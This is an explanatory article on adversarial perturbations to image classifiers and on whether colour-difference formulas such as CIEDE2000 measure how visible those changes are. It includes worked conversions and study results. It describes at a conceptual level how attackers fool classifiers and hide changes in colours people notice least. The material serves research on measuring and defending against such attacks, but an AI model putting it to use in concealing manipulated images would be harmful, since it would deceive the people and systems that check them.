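# Using colour-difference formulas such as CIEDE2000 to limit adversarial changes to images

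## Adversarial perturbations and the problem with measuring them in RGB

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes such as "dog" or "ostrich". Attackers usually want people not to notice the change, so papers on attacks report its size. Nearly all of them compute that size from the red, green and blue (RGB) values of the pixels, which track human colour vision poorly. Since about 2019, some researchers have instead used colour-difference formulas, which colour scientists built to predict how different two colours look. The main one is CIEDE2000, a standard of the International Commission on Illumination (CIE).

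### How a small change misleads a classifier

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers often divide these by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A thumbnail of 32 × 32 pixels is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers. From this list, a neural-network classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become roughly 88%, 12% and under 1%. To make this classifier answer "dog", an attacker needs to change the pixels so that the dog logit rises above the cat logit, which can be done while the picture still looks like a cat.

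Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported that tiny adversarial changes to an image can fool a classifier. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a survey by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), reproduces an example from the 2013 paper, in which a faint pattern added to a picture of a dog makes the network AlexNet label it an ostrich.

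An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong label, such as "ostrich", and untargeted if any wrong label will do, which is easier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its internal parameters, and can compute the gradient, which is how much a slight increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access but can try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a different model and then using it on the target. This can work because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, the same perturbation can also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data.

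Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method, an early and very simple white-box attack, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction the gradient indicates will increase the error. One step is often enough to make the model misclassify the image.

### Norms and the two standard problems

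Call the original image x, the altered image x′ and the perturbation δ = x′ − x. The usual measures of its size are the Lp norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define as

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where n is the number of pixel values. With p = 2 this is the L2 norm, the root of the summed squares. As p grows the largest change dominates the sum, and the L∞ norm is simply that largest change. Some papers also use L0, a count of the pixels that differ.

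Three grey pixels, with one brightness value each on the 0–255 scale, are enough to show how the norms behave.

| Change to the three pixels | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| +4, −3, 0 | √(16 + 9 + 0) = 5 | 4 |
| 0, 0, +5 | √25 = 5 | 5 |
| +4, +4, +4 | √48 ≈ 6.9 | 4 |

The top two changes have the same L2 norm, although one of them falls entirely on a single pixel. The top and bottom changes have the same L∞ norm, although the bottom one brightens the whole image. Shuffling the numbers within a row, or flipping their signs, leaves every norm unchanged. An Lp norm therefore does not depend on where in the picture a change falls, what colour was there before, or whether it altered the red, green or blue channel.

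Researchers adopted these norms for reasons other than evidence from vision experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues favoured L∞ because digital devices round their measurements and so lose changes below a certain size. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since the number of altered pixels matters to a human observer as well as the largest alteration. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work that treated Lp norms as reasonable approximations, but acknowledged that no distance measure matches human judgments of similarity perfectly. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers still regularly default to p = 1, 2 or ∞ without investigating the choice.

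Whatever the measure, attackers mostly try to solve one of two problems. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, state both for a general distance D:

- Find an error within a budget: find δ such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong and D(x + δ, x) ≤ ε.
- Find the smallest change that causes an error: minimize D(x + δ, x), on condition that the classifier gets x + δ wrong.

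In both formulations, the pixel values of x + δ must stay in the valid range. The minimization is harder to solve but more informative. If the smallest successful change to an image has size 0.8, then errors are possible at every budget of 0.8 or more and at no smaller budget. D can be the L2 norm or a measure built on CIEDE2000 without changing the rest of the formulation. The methods for solving it may have to change, because many fast attacks exploit the simple geometry of Lp norms.

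### Three things "imperceptible" can mean

Papers on attacks often call a perturbation imperceptible when they have shown only that its norm is small. Measuring the norm requires no observer, and a small norm does not show that a person would be unable to tell the altered image from the original when seeing them side by side. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call a change indistinguishable if a person cannot detect it in such a comparison. They prefer this word because it emphasizes the comparison with a starting point. They distinguish this from the looser requirement that an input be non-suspicious, meaning that someone who sees it alone takes it for a real one.

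These properties can easily occur separately. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, gives the example of a background wall, which looks natural in many colours. If the wall is digitally repainted, a viewer who never saw the original has no reason for suspicion, yet the two versions are plainly different side by side and the norm of the change is large. A change with a small norm can also leave visible traces. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses a common L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale, and does not claim that its changes are invisible, because close inspection reveals them in a minority of its images. Visibility can also differ between attacks with the same budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people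 had to pick the more heavily altered half of a set of images from four attacks, all with an L∞ budget of 16. They picked 84% of one attack's images and only about 30% of those from each of two others.

Even an automatic measure that improves on the norm does not fully match what a person sees. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports two measures of image similarity for each perturbation budget. The paper presents good scores only as evidence of lower measured distortion and does not call the perturbations imperceptible.

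Colour-difference limits are meant to keep an altered image indistinguishable from the original. A formula such as CIEDE2000 estimates how different the original and altered colours look. It doesn't account for which colours are plausible for a wall or a face, so it would assign a large difference to a repainted wall even if the new colour were plausible.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic attack that strictly required the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. A person who re-streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for instance, can visibly crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers also want the stream to get through. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) suggests two other uses. An attacker might slip altered images into training data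 past the people who label it, and ordinary users might alter their own photographs to protect them from automatic classification. The labellers never see the originals, so an unsuspicious image would probably be enough. Privacy is a better case for indistinguishability, since the owner of a photograph knows the original and may refuse a tool that visibly spoils it.

### Why a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient

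Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that keeping the Lp distance between two images within a commonly used threshold ε is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look similar. Two images can look alike, they say, even when the distance exceeds ε, and can look different even when it doesn't.

Slightly shifted or rotated images are evidence that a small Lp distance is not necessary for two images to look alike. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom and colleagues caused classifiers to make mistakes using only small rotations and translations. Sharif and colleagues measured two of the resulting 32 × 32 images, including one of a dog that the network classified as a cat. Each still resembles its original, but the L2 distance is at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and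 the L∞ distance is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. Nearly every pixel value has changed, because each pixel now shows what a neighbouring pixel showed before. A limit on the norm tight enough to be useful would exclude these images, and a defence designed around that limit would leave the classifier vulnerable to them.

They also ran online studies with 399 people. In the L2 study, they made two adversarial versions of each of 100 small photographs, both at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the original. They started one version from an image with high structural similarity to the original, a standard measure of image quality, and the other from an image with low structural similarity. Separate groups of participants then chose which of ten categories each picture showed. Average accuracy was 93% on the originals, 89% on the high-similarity versions and 57% on the low-similarity versions.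 Because both altered sets were at the same L2 distance, that distance could not distinguish changes that barely affected recognition from those that made it much harder. With an L∞ distance of 0.1, accuracy fell from 91% on the originals to 36% on the worse versions. In an L0 study, where one of the team edited about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits by hand, accuracy fell from 95% to 3%.

These thresholds are generous. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a thumbnail, an L2 distance of 6 changes every value by about 28 steps, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times the 8/255 budget. Sharif and colleagues concede that a lower threshold might be sufficient, though attacks might then find no successful perturbation. They add that their result concerns what the thresholds allow and does not show that the changes in previously published adversarial images are visible. Some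 threshold is certainly low enough, since Carlini and Wagner fooled a large classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a one-step difference that nobody can see.

The objection that RGB limits exclude changes nobody would notice is therefore stronger than the objection that they allow noticeable ones. A tighter limit can keep out the noticeable changes, though it makes the attack less effective. It also excludes even more of the changes that nobody would notice.

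### Distances that follow perceived colour

People overlook some large changes in colour, just as they overlook shifts of an image. Zhao and colleagues took a patch of saturated green (RGB 15, 240, 15) and added the same random noise, of up to 15 steps in either direction, to the green channel of one copy and the blue channel of another. The noise is visible only in the copy with the altered green channel. Every Lp norm of the noise is the same for both copies, because these norms don't depend on which channel is changed. The demonstration is a figure rather than an experiment with observers, but readers can check it on a screen.

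Equal steps in RGB do not look equally large. In a perceptually uniform colour space, the distance between any two colours would match the difference that people perceive. The CIE designed its 1976 CIELAB space with that aim. CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness (L*), its position between green and red (a*) and its position between blue and yellow (b*). It is much closer to uniform than RGB, but still only approximately uniform, and it is known to be less accurate for blues. CIEDE2000 starts from CIELAB coordinates and corrects the distance for much of the remaining unevenness.

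If some RGB changes are nearly invisible and others of the same size are obvious, an attacker who limits the RGB norm is limiting the wrong quantity. Larger perturbations tend to fool classifiers more reliably, so an attacker can benefit from concentrating the change in colours where people are least likely to notice it. Zhao and colleagues asked whether a perceptual measure could allow larger RGB changes that still go unseen. They did not expect a dramatic difference where the perturbation was already small. A colour formula does not help with the shifted dog image either, because it also compares pixels at the same position.

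## Calculating the CIEDE2000 difference between two pixels

CIEDE2000 turns the CIELAB coordinates of two colours into a single number, ΔE00. Image files hold RGB values, so the two pixels must first be converted to CIELAB. For example, Zhao and colleagues used the saturated green (15, 240, 15) for their noise patches. Lowering its G value by 15 levels gives (15, 225, 15), and raising its B value by 15 levels gives (15, 240, 30). The two changes have the same size under every Lp norm.

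### From stored RGB values to CIELAB

Most images on the web use the sRGB encoding, in which the stored numbers are not proportional to light. sRGB reserves more of its 256 levels for dark tones, where people notice smaller steps. To decode a stored value v, divide it by 255 to get c. The linear value, which is proportional to light, is then

c / 12.92 if c ≤ 0.04045, and ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 otherwise.

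Lowering the stored G value from 240 to 225 reduces the channel's light from 0.8714 to 0.7529 of its maximum, a drop of 0.1184. Raising B from 15 to 30 increases that channel's light from 0.0048 to 0.0130, a rise of only 0.0082, or about one-fourteenth as much.

The linear values R, G and B then go into XYZ, the coordinate system that the CIE introduced in 1931:

X = 0.4124 R + 0.3576 G + 0.1805 B

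Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

Z = 0.0193 R + 0.1192 G + 0.9505 B

The original green has X = 0.3144, Y = 0.6246 and Z = 0.1085. Y is the luminance, the amount of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity. Green contributes about ten times as much to Y as blue does. Lowering G reduces Y by 0.0847, while raising B increases it by 0.0006.

Distances in XYZ are a poor guide to how different two colours look. *Development of colour-difference formulae* (Luo, 2002) explains that the CIE designed XYZ so that colours that look the same get the same numbers. It did not consider how differences between the numbers would relate to differences in appearance. On the two-dimensional colour chart derived from XYZ, the distances between pairs of colours that look equally different can vary by a factor of ten.

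CIELAB reduces this unevenness by comparing each coordinate with that of a reference white and taking a cube root. For D65, a standard form of daylight, the white has Xn = 0.9505, Yn = 1 and Zn = 1.0888. The formulas are

L* = 116 f(Y/Yn) − 16

a* = 500 [f(X/Xn) − f(Y/Yn)]

b* = 200 [f(Y/Yn) − f(Z/Zn)]

where f(t) is the cube root of t if t > (6/29)³, and t / (3 × (6/29)²) + 4/29 for darker values. For the original green, the three values of f are 0.6916 for X, 0.8548 for Y and 0.4636 for Z. These give a lightness of 83.16 on a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white.

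The remaining step is to convert a* and b* to chroma and hue. Chroma is the distance from grey, C* = √(a*² + b*²). Hue is the angle h of the point (a*, b*), measured from the positive a* axis, so reds lie near 0°, yellows near 90°, greens towards 180° and blues near 270°.

| | Original (15, 240, 15) | G lowered to 225 | B raised to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* | 83.16 | 78.45 | 83.19 |
| a* | −81.59 | −77.60 | −81.18 |
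| b* | 78.24 | 74.34 | 76.12 |
| Chroma C* | 113.04 | 107.46 | 111.29 |
| Hue h | 136.20° | 136.23° | 136.84° |

The older colour-difference formula, ΔE76, is the straight-line distance between two of these points:

ΔE76 = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²)

The Euclidean distance in CIELAB is √(4.70² + 3.99² + 3.90²) = 7.29 for the change to G and √(0.03² + 0.41² + 2.12²) = 2.16 for the change to B. By this measure, the first change is 3.4 times as large as the second.

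### The five corrections in CIEDE2000

Colour scientists test a formula by asking observers which colours look equally different from a central colour. If CIELAB were uniform, those colours would form circles of the same size on a plot of a* against b*. In practice they form ellipses, which are small near grey and grow as chroma increases. CIEDE2000 makes five corrections to CIELAB to fit these results more closely.

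The calculation starts with the correction for greys. Near the neutral point the ellipses are taller than they are wide, so a step along the a* axis looks bigger than an equal step along b*, and ΔE76 understates it. With C̄* as the mean chroma of the two colours, the formula stretches a* as follows:

G = 0.5 × (1 − √(C̄*⁷ / (C̄*⁷ + 25⁷)))

a′ = (1 + G) a*

This G is a scaling factor, not the green channel. It is 0.5 for greys and close to zero for saturated colours. L* and b* stay as they are. The formula then recalculates chroma (C′) and hue (h′) from a′ and b*. If both a′ and b* are zero, it sets h′ to zero.

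The differences between colours 1 and 2 are

ΔL′ = L*₂ − L*₁

ΔC′ = C′₂ − C′₁

ΔH′ = 2 √(C′₁C′₂) sin(Δh′/2)

Here Δh′ is h′₂ − h′₁, minus 360° if that difference is above 180°, or plus 360° if it is below −180°. If either chroma is zero, Δh′ is zero. The last formula turns the angle into a distance, because one degree of hue separates two vivid colours more than two dull ones.

The weights depend on the two colours' mean lightness L̄, mean chroma C̄′ and mean hue h̄′. For hues more than 180° apart, the mean hue is (h₁′ + h₂′ + 360°)/2 if the hues sum to less than 360°, and (h₁′ + h₂′ − 360°)/2 otherwise. If either chroma is zero, the mean hue is the sum of the two hues. Sharma, Wu and Dalal set out these cases in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula* (2005) because the original publications left some of them ambiguous. The cases also make the formula discontinuous at certain colour pairs,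 which matters for gradient-based attacks.

Lightness differences have the weight

SL = 1 + 0.015 (L̄ − 50)² / √(20 + (L̄ − 50)²)

ΔE76 treats a lightness step as equally visible everywhere on the scale, but observers are more sensitive to lightness differences when the two samples are close in lightness to the background. This effect is called crispening. In CIEDE2000, SL is 1 at a lightness of 50, which matches the mid-grey background the formula assumes, and rises to about 1.75 at black and white. Since the formula divides the lightness difference by SL, a step near black or white counts for a little over half as much as one in the middle. Earlier formulas either didn't weight lightness or used a weight that rose steadily from black to white. Luo called the disagreement between the older and newer experiments "a mystery", but found the newer ones convincing.

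Chroma differences have the weight

SC = 1 + 0.045 C̄′

Dividing the chroma difference by SC corrects ΔE76's tendency to exaggerate differences between saturated colours. At a chroma of 100, SC is 5.5, so a chroma difference counts for less than a fifth of what it would near grey.

The weight for hue differences also grows with chroma, but it varies around the colour circle:

SH = 1 + 0.015 C̄′ T

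T = 1 + 0.32 cos(3h̄′ + 6°) + 0.24 cos(2h̄′) − 0.20 cos(4h̄′ − 63°) − 0.17 cos(h̄′ − 30°)

ΔE76 has no such adjustment, although the visibility of a hue difference depends on which hue it is.

A rotation term handles blues. Elsewhere on the plot, the ellipses generally point towards grey, and separate weights for chroma and hue can reproduce them. The ellipses for blues are tilted, in a similar direction in seven separate studies. CIEDE2000 therefore includes

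Δθ = 30° × exp(−((h̄′ − 275°) / 25°)²)

RC = 2 √(C̄′⁷ / (C̄′⁷ + 25⁷))

RT = −sin(2Δθ) × RC

RT is close to zero except near a hue of 275°, where it can reach about −1.7. It multiplies the product of the chroma and hue differences, so the signs of those differences matter. Sharma and colleagues list two blues with a lightness of 50 and (a*, b*) coordinates of (2.68, −79.78) and (0, −82.75). Their chroma and hue differences have opposite signs, so the rotation term raises ΔE00 from 1.61 to 2.04.

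The complete formula is

ΔE00 = √[ (ΔL′/(kL SL))² + (ΔC′/(kC SC))² + (ΔH′/(kH SH))² + RT × (ΔC′/(kC SC)) × (ΔH′/(kH SH)) ]

The constants kL, kC and kH adjust for the material or the viewing conditions. All three are 1 under the reference conditions, and usually in graphic arts too. The textile industry commonly sets kL to 2, which halves the contribution of lightness.

The five corrections improve the formula's fit to observers' judgements by very different amounts. *CIE/ISO new standard* (Melgosa, 2013) reports the effect of removing each one, using STRESS, a percentage measure of disagreement with observers where zero is a perfect fit. The full formula scores 27.5. Removing the chroma weight adds 17.7 points, and removing the hue weight adds 6.4. Removing any one of the other three adds between 1.2 and 2.1 points. All five corrections improve the fit by a statistically significant amount.

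The weights in CIEDE2000 depend on both colours being compared, so the formula does not define a new colour space in which an attacker could measure straight-line distances. ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2022), the current standard for the formula, therefore restricts the primed coordinates to calculating differences.

### The green patch worked through

The chroma is above 107, so the correction for greys is negligible (G is below 0.00001). The hue, about 136°, is far enough from blue that RT is also effectively zero. With all three constants set to 1, the rest of the calculation is as follows.

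| | G lowered to 225 | B raised to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| ΔL′ divided by SL | −4.70 / 1.46 = −3.23 | 0.03 / 1.49 = 0.02 |
| ΔC′ divided by SC | −5.57 / 5.96 = −0.94 | −1.75 / 6.05 = −0.29 |
| ΔH′ divided by SH | 0.05 / 3.23 = 0.02 | 1.26 / 3.27 = 0.38 |
| ΔE00 | 3.36 | 0.48 |
| ΔE76 | 7.29 | 2.16 |

Under CIEDE2000, the difference from changing G is seven times the difference from changing B, up from 3.4 times under ΔE76. Lowering G mostly darkens the pixel, and the lightness weight reduces that difference by only about a third. Raising B barely changes lightness but shifts chroma and hue, and at this level of saturation the formula divides the chroma difference by about six and the hue difference by about three. With the textile setting of kL = 2, the difference from changing G would fall from 3.36 to 1.86, while the difference from changing B would stay at 0.48.

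This is why the noise of Zhao and colleagues is visible only in the patch with altered G values. In that patch, a pixel can differ from the original by up to 3.4, and neighbouring pixels with G values of 225 and 255 can differ from each other by 6.5. In the patch with altered B values, the equivalent maximums are about 0.5 and 0.8. Rony and colleagues' rule of thumb is that differences below 1 are imperceptible, those between 1 and 2 are visible on close examination, and those between 2 and 10 are visible at a glance. The patch with altered G values should therefore look noisy, and the one with altered B values should look flat.

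How well a perturbation is hidden depends at least as much on the pixel's original colour as on the channel changed. Raising R by 15 levels in the same green gives a ΔE00 of only 0.23, so red noise would be even harder to see there than blue noise. R and B are both very low in this colour, so 15 levels add little light compared with the green already present. On a mid-grey of (128, 128, 128), raising B by 15 gives a ΔE00 of about 7.7, or 16 times the figure for the green patch. Lowering G by 15 gives about 11.6. An attacker who limits ΔE00 can therefore change RGB values most in strongly saturated colours and much less in greys.

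### The judgments behind the weights

The weights come from experiments in which people compared physical samples of paint, textiles and other materials. By the late 1990s, industry was using two competing standards, CMC and CIE94, and both fitted the results poorly for blues and greys. The CIE formed a committee in 1998 to produce a single better formula. Luo, Cui and Rigg described the new formula in 2001 in *The development of the CIE 2000 colour‐difference formula*.

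They fitted it to four sets of judgments, which Luo considered the most reliable available:

- **BFD-perceptibility**, with 2,776 pairs. Luo and Rigg, at the University of Bradford, combined earlier experiments on paint, textiles and other materials. They used new judgments of more than 500 pairs of wool samples to bring the old results onto a common scale.
- **Witt**, with 418 pairs.
- **Kim and Nobbs**, with 307 pairs of glossy acrylic paint samples.
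- **RIT–DuPont**, with 156 results for glossy acrylic paint around 19 central colours. Each result is the size at which a colour difference looked equal to that of a fixed, nearly grey pair about one CIELAB unit apart.

The two common methods were to compare the difference between two samples with that of a fixed pair, or to rate it against a scale of grey pairs with steadily larger differences. The committee used only judgments of how large a difference looked. It excluded judgments of whether a colour match was commercially acceptable, because production costs and customers' opinions affect those. It also weighted the data so that the three smaller sets counted about as much as the largest.

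On the combined data, CIEDE2000 has an error of 32.6 and ΔE76 has an error of 56.3, on a scale where 30 corresponds to roughly 30%. As Luo acknowledges, some advantage was to be expected because the committee fitted the formula to these same data. The gain is smaller on the RIT–DuPont set, where CIEDE2000 scores 19.0 and ΔE76 scores 22.1, and a formula from Leeds does better than both. Part of the remaining error comes from the observers, whose judgments have an error of about 10% in careful experiments with 20 or more people. An error of around a third is too small to reverse a comparison between 3.36 and 0.48, but it makes a strict threshold at 1 doubtful for any single pair of colours.

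ISO/CIE specify that the formula is meant for an observer with normal colour vision looking at two uniform samples that touch along an edge, on a mid-grey background, under simulated daylight at 1,000 lux. Together the samples must cover more than 4° of the visual field. A screen pixel a quarter of a millimetre wide, seen from 60 centimetres, covers about 0.024°. Applying the formula to single pixels therefore extrapolates beyond these conditions, and tests on real images show the consequences.

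The reference conditions also limit the size of the difference to between 0 and 5 CIELAB units. The change to G in the example, with a ΔE76 of 7.29, is outside this range, and the changes of about 8 to 11 units on mid-grey are further outside it. ISO/CIE warn of limitations below 2 units, and Melgosa shows that the accuracy of every formula tested drops sharply below 1. This is a problem for research on adversarial perturbations, because a one-level change to a single channel is usually smaller than 1 unit. The formula is most reliable for differences of a few units, but attackers who want their changes to go unnoticed try to avoid differences that large.

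### What the conversion assumes about an image

The RGB values in a file identify a colour only if the encoding and white point are specified. Image datasets often lack this information. Rony and colleagues assume sRGB with a D65 white point because they do not know how the images in their datasets were captured.

Assuming the wrong encoding changes every CIELAB coordinate, but it may change the colour differences much less. If the three greens were actually in Adobe RGB, which some photographers use because it covers more saturated greens, the chroma of the original would be about 157 instead of 113. But ΔE00 would be about 3.3 for the change to G and 0.5 for the change to B, nearly the same as before. The differences could change more for other colours.

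The D65 assumption treats the brightest value in the file, (255, 255, 255), as the white to which the viewer's eyes have adapted. It also requires a screen that reproduces sRGB accurately; a laptop with a warm evening filter shows different colours from those the calculation describes. ISO/CIE allow the formula on displays only when they simulate objects that reflect or transmit light. Areas that appear to give off light and areas with mirror-like reflections are excluded, so a lit lamp or a glint on a car in a photograph falls outside the standard even when the encoding is known.

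## Turning pixel differences into a limit for the whole image

CIEDE2000 compares two colours, so comparing a 299 × 299 image with its original pixel by pixel gives 89,401 values of ΔE00. To limit the change to the whole image, an attacker needs a rule that reduces these values to a single number, and the choice of rule affects which changes the limit allows.

### Four ways to combine the differences

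Zhao and colleagues use the L2 norm of the map, which they call C2. If d₁ to dₙ are the ΔE00 values of the n pixels, then

C2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Other options are the mean, a high percentile and the maximum. The 99th percentile, for example, is the colour difference that 99% of the pixels do not exceed. The table shows the result of each rule for four changes to a 299 × 299 image. The last three change only the pixels inside a block.

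| Change in ΔE00 | C2 | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image by 0.2 | 59.8 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60 × 60 block by 1 | 60 | 0.040 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 block by 3 | 60 | 0.013 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 × 6 block by 10 | 60 | 0.004 | 0 | 10 |

C2 is almost the same in all four rows because the C2 of a square block is its side length times its colour difference. A limit of 60 would allow both a faint change across the whole image and a small block of a plainly different colour.

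A limit on the mean restricts concentrated changes even less. With a mean limit of 0.2, an attacker could change every pixel in a 42 × 42 block by 10, for a C2 of 420. A limit on the 99th percentile does not restrict the most altered 1% of pixels, so a 29 × 29 block could take any colour. A limit on the maximum prevents this, but it can rule out an otherwise faint perturbation because of one pixel that nobody would notice. It also allows every pixel to change by the full amount, so C2 can reach 299 with a maximum of 1.

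The choice between a percentile and the maximum can change a study's conclusion. Foster and Reeves (2022), in *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments*, simulated daylight changes in 50 outdoor scenes and estimated how much the surfaces would appear to change colour. The largest difference exceeded their detection threshold in almost every scene, the 95th percentile in 60% of scenes, and the 90th percentile in 44%. Foster and Reeves consider percentiles more robust than the maximum.

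C2 has a practical advantage for attacks that follow gradients. Its gradient with respect to each pixel's difference is dᵢ/C2, so an attack that reduces C2 puts the most weight on the pixels that differ most. The mean's gradient is the same for every pixel's difference, while the maximum's is nonzero only for the largest.

Like the Lp norms, the four rules ignore where the altered pixels are, although a compact block is usually easier to see than the same pixels scattered across the image. ΔE00 also has no sign, so the rules cannot distinguish a uniform shift from random noise. According to earlier work by McCann, cited in Hong and Luo's *A new algorithm for calculating perceived colour difference of images*, large errors in a reproduced image look small when they all go in the same direction, because the eye adapts, while small random errors look large. Most adversarial perturbations are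 closer to the random case.

Hong and Luo also tested the mean directly. They altered a picture of a woman with a glass in two ways. In one version they shifted every pixel by the same colour difference, and in the other they changed only the skin, the blue dress and the decorations. The mean ΔE76 was 3.75 for the first and 3.72 for the second, yet all ten observers judged the local change to be much larger. The result was the same for a second picture, with means of 3.81 and 3.78. C2 would have ranked these pairs correctly, since squaring gives more weight to large differences, but the experiment does not show whether C2 would match observers in general.

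Their own rule groups pixels by hue and gives more weight to the most common hues. It then squares each group's average difference and divides by 4, which increases differences above 4 and reduces those below it. The rule gave 3.60 for the uniform change and 8.98 for the local one. They tested it on only two pictures and compared only the ranking with human judgments.

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) attack traffic signs with a printed patch that follows the sign's edge. They convert the patch and a surrounding ring to CIELAB, average the colours in each region, and calculate one ΔE76 between the two averages. This can miss any pattern inside the patch. A checkerboard of black (L* = 0) and white (L* = 100) averages to a mid-grey with L* = 50, so its difference from a plain ring of that grey is zero. Ji and colleagues add separate terms for texture, which gain weight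 as the average colours get closer.

### Published totals in per-pixel terms

C2 grows with the number of pixels, so its value means little without the size of the image. Dividing C2 by the square root of the number of pixels (the side length, for a square image) gives the root-mean-square (RMS) difference, a kind of average that emphasizes large values.

Zhao and colleagues report C2 averaged over 1,000 images of 299 × 299 pixels. In their main targeted experiment, an attack that minimizes CIEDE2000 had the lowest average, and a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method had the highest. The middle value below is from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

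| Average C2 | RMS ΔE00 | Most pixels that could differ by 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 57.1 | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| 114.4 | 0.38 | 14.6% |
| 318.0 | 1.06 | 100% |

The last column follows from the definition of C2, because each pixel that differs by at least 1 adds at least 1 to the sum of squares. An image with a C2 of 57.1 can therefore contain at most 57.1², or about 3,260, such pixels, which is enough to fill a 57 × 57 block. The same C2 also allows a 19 × 19 block with a difference of 3. An RMS of 0.19 therefore does not guarantee that a change is invisible, even if nobody can see a difference of 0.19 between two uniform patches. The published figures are also averages over many images, so some images have a higher C2.

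The conversion is reliable only if the totals are, and Rony and colleagues found errors in the code that Zhao and colleagues used for CIEDE2000. Rony and colleagues' own figures appear to use a different scale, although they describe adding up the differences in the same way. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, they report a typical median of 3.42 for an attack that averages 26.6 in the original paper. Two of their three classifiers had been trained to resist attacks, which should have raised the median. The two papers' totals are therefore not safe to compare directly.

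More recent work gives much larger differences. Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight methods that alter photographs to stop image generators from learning a person's face. They limited the L∞ norm during the attack and calculated the L2 norm of the CIEDE2000 map afterwards. Their images measure 512 × 512 pixels, so dividing the L2 norm by 512 gives the RMS difference. With an L∞ limit of 4/255, L2 norms of 863 to 1,263 become RMS differences of 1.7 to 2.5. With a limit of 16/255, norms of 3,413 to 4,410 become 6.7 to 8.6.

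The colour totals also rank the methods differently than other measures do. Averaged over all budgets, AdvDM had the best peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on squared errors in pixel values, but the second-worst CIEDE2000 score.

### Where the visibility bands come from

Rony and colleagues give a rule of thumb that differences become visible on close examination at 1 and at a glance at 2, but they cite no experiment for it. The same thresholds appear on a help page, *What does Delta E (ΔE or dE) signify*, as a rule of thumb for "non-technical practitioners". The page calls them "just suggestions" and says that a difference of 1 can be visible in neutral colours.

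The bands probably come from trade practice, where the limits vary. Techkon, a maker of measuring instruments for printers, calls differences up to 0.2 unnoticeable and larger ones up to 1.0 already noticeable. A 2026 chemistry paper, *Smart red berry-derived carbon nanofiber-polyethylene imine beads for controlled urea release*, puts the line between differences visible on a close look and obvious ones at 3 instead of 2.

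The help page gives the bands for Delta E in general and then recommends CIEDE2000 as a newer method, but the same change can fall into different bands depending on the formula. The blue change to the saturated green patch would be visible at a glance according to its ΔE76 of 2.16, but imperceptible according to its ΔE00 of 0.48.

Measured thresholds are a better guide, though they depend on the task. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that observers detect at a stated rate, often half the time, so they can often see a change at the threshold. Foster and Reeves report that researchers usually quote a threshold of about 1.0 CIELAB unit. For whole images of natural scenes, they use an estimate of about 2.2, averaged over observers, and note that other work found smaller values. *How Good Are RGB Cameras Retrieving Colors of Natural Scenes and Paintings* (2020) cites the same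 2.2 for complex images. If that estimate is right, a difference in the band for changes visible at a glance may be only just detectable in a photograph.

People accept colour differences larger than the smallest they can detect. Xu, Tong and Gong (2013) found in *Color difference evaluation for digital images* that the average acceptable difference was nearly twice the perceptible one. An attacker who wants an altered image to be indistinguishable from the original needs to use the lower threshold, the one for perceptible differences.

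Neither threshold transfers easily to adversarial perturbations. The 2.2 figure is in ΔE76, and the ratio between ΔE76 and ΔE00 varies with the colour. Experiments on image thresholds have also used kinds of change that differ from adversarial perturbations. For instance, Song and Luo (2000) systematically altered the lightness, chroma or hue of four images in *Testing Color-Difference Formulae on Complex Images Using a CRT Monitor*. According to Hong and Luo, that study found that the formulas' weights needed adjusting for photographs, possibly by a different amount for each photograph. A threshold for a smooth shift in colour may be wrong for fine noise or for a change confined to one object.

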